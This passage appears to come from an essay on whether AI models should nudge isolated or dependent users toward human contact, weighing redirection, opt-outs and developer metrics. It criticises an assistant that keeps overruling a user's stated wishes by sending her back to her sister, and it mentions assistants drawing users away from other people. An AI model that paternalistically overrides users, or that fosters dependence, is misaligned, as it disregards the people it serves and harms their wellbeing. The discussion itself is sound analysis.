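For the housebound widower, this seems right. Telling him each evening to call a friend would remind him that he has none. About a quarter of the Claude users whom Sharma and colleagues classed as dependent had no working support, so his situation is not rare among them. People like him may also leave for a companion app that does less to discourage dependence.

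Redirection can also be disrespectful to people who do have friends. If a woman says she has already talked to her sister and now wants to think aloud, her request is reasonable, and an assistant that keeps sending her back to her sister is overruling her about how to spend her own evening. Assistants have seldom pushed back this much in practice, though stricter rules could change that. Anthropic found that Claude resisted what the user wanted in fewer than 10% of coaching and counselling conversations, usually for safety reasons.

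The objection is strongest against rules that make the assistant withhold comfort or interrupt it. It is weaker against a path-specific objective, which still rewards the assistant for consoling the widower. It is also weaker against a minimum standard for human contact applied to groups of users, which doesn't require the assistant to raise the subject with him. If either of these remedies makes the assistant slightly less soothing on average, some isolated people will still be worse off, and a developer should measure by how much.

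An assistant could also adapt to what it knows about the user. It might mention other people once, drop the subject if the user has nobody or asks it to stop, and return to it if a neighbour or new colleague comes up. But people misjudge their own isolation. Someone in despair may say that nobody cares about them when a brother would drive over that night. A friend would probably ask about the brother, but an assistant that believes the user may never bring him up. Doubting such claims may insult users who are telling the truth.

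Letting users turn the suggestions off would respect their wishes, but the people an assistant has already drawn away from others may be the most eager to turn them off. A developer could still allow this without treating these users' higher mood scores afterwards as a reason to stop making the suggestions to everyone else.
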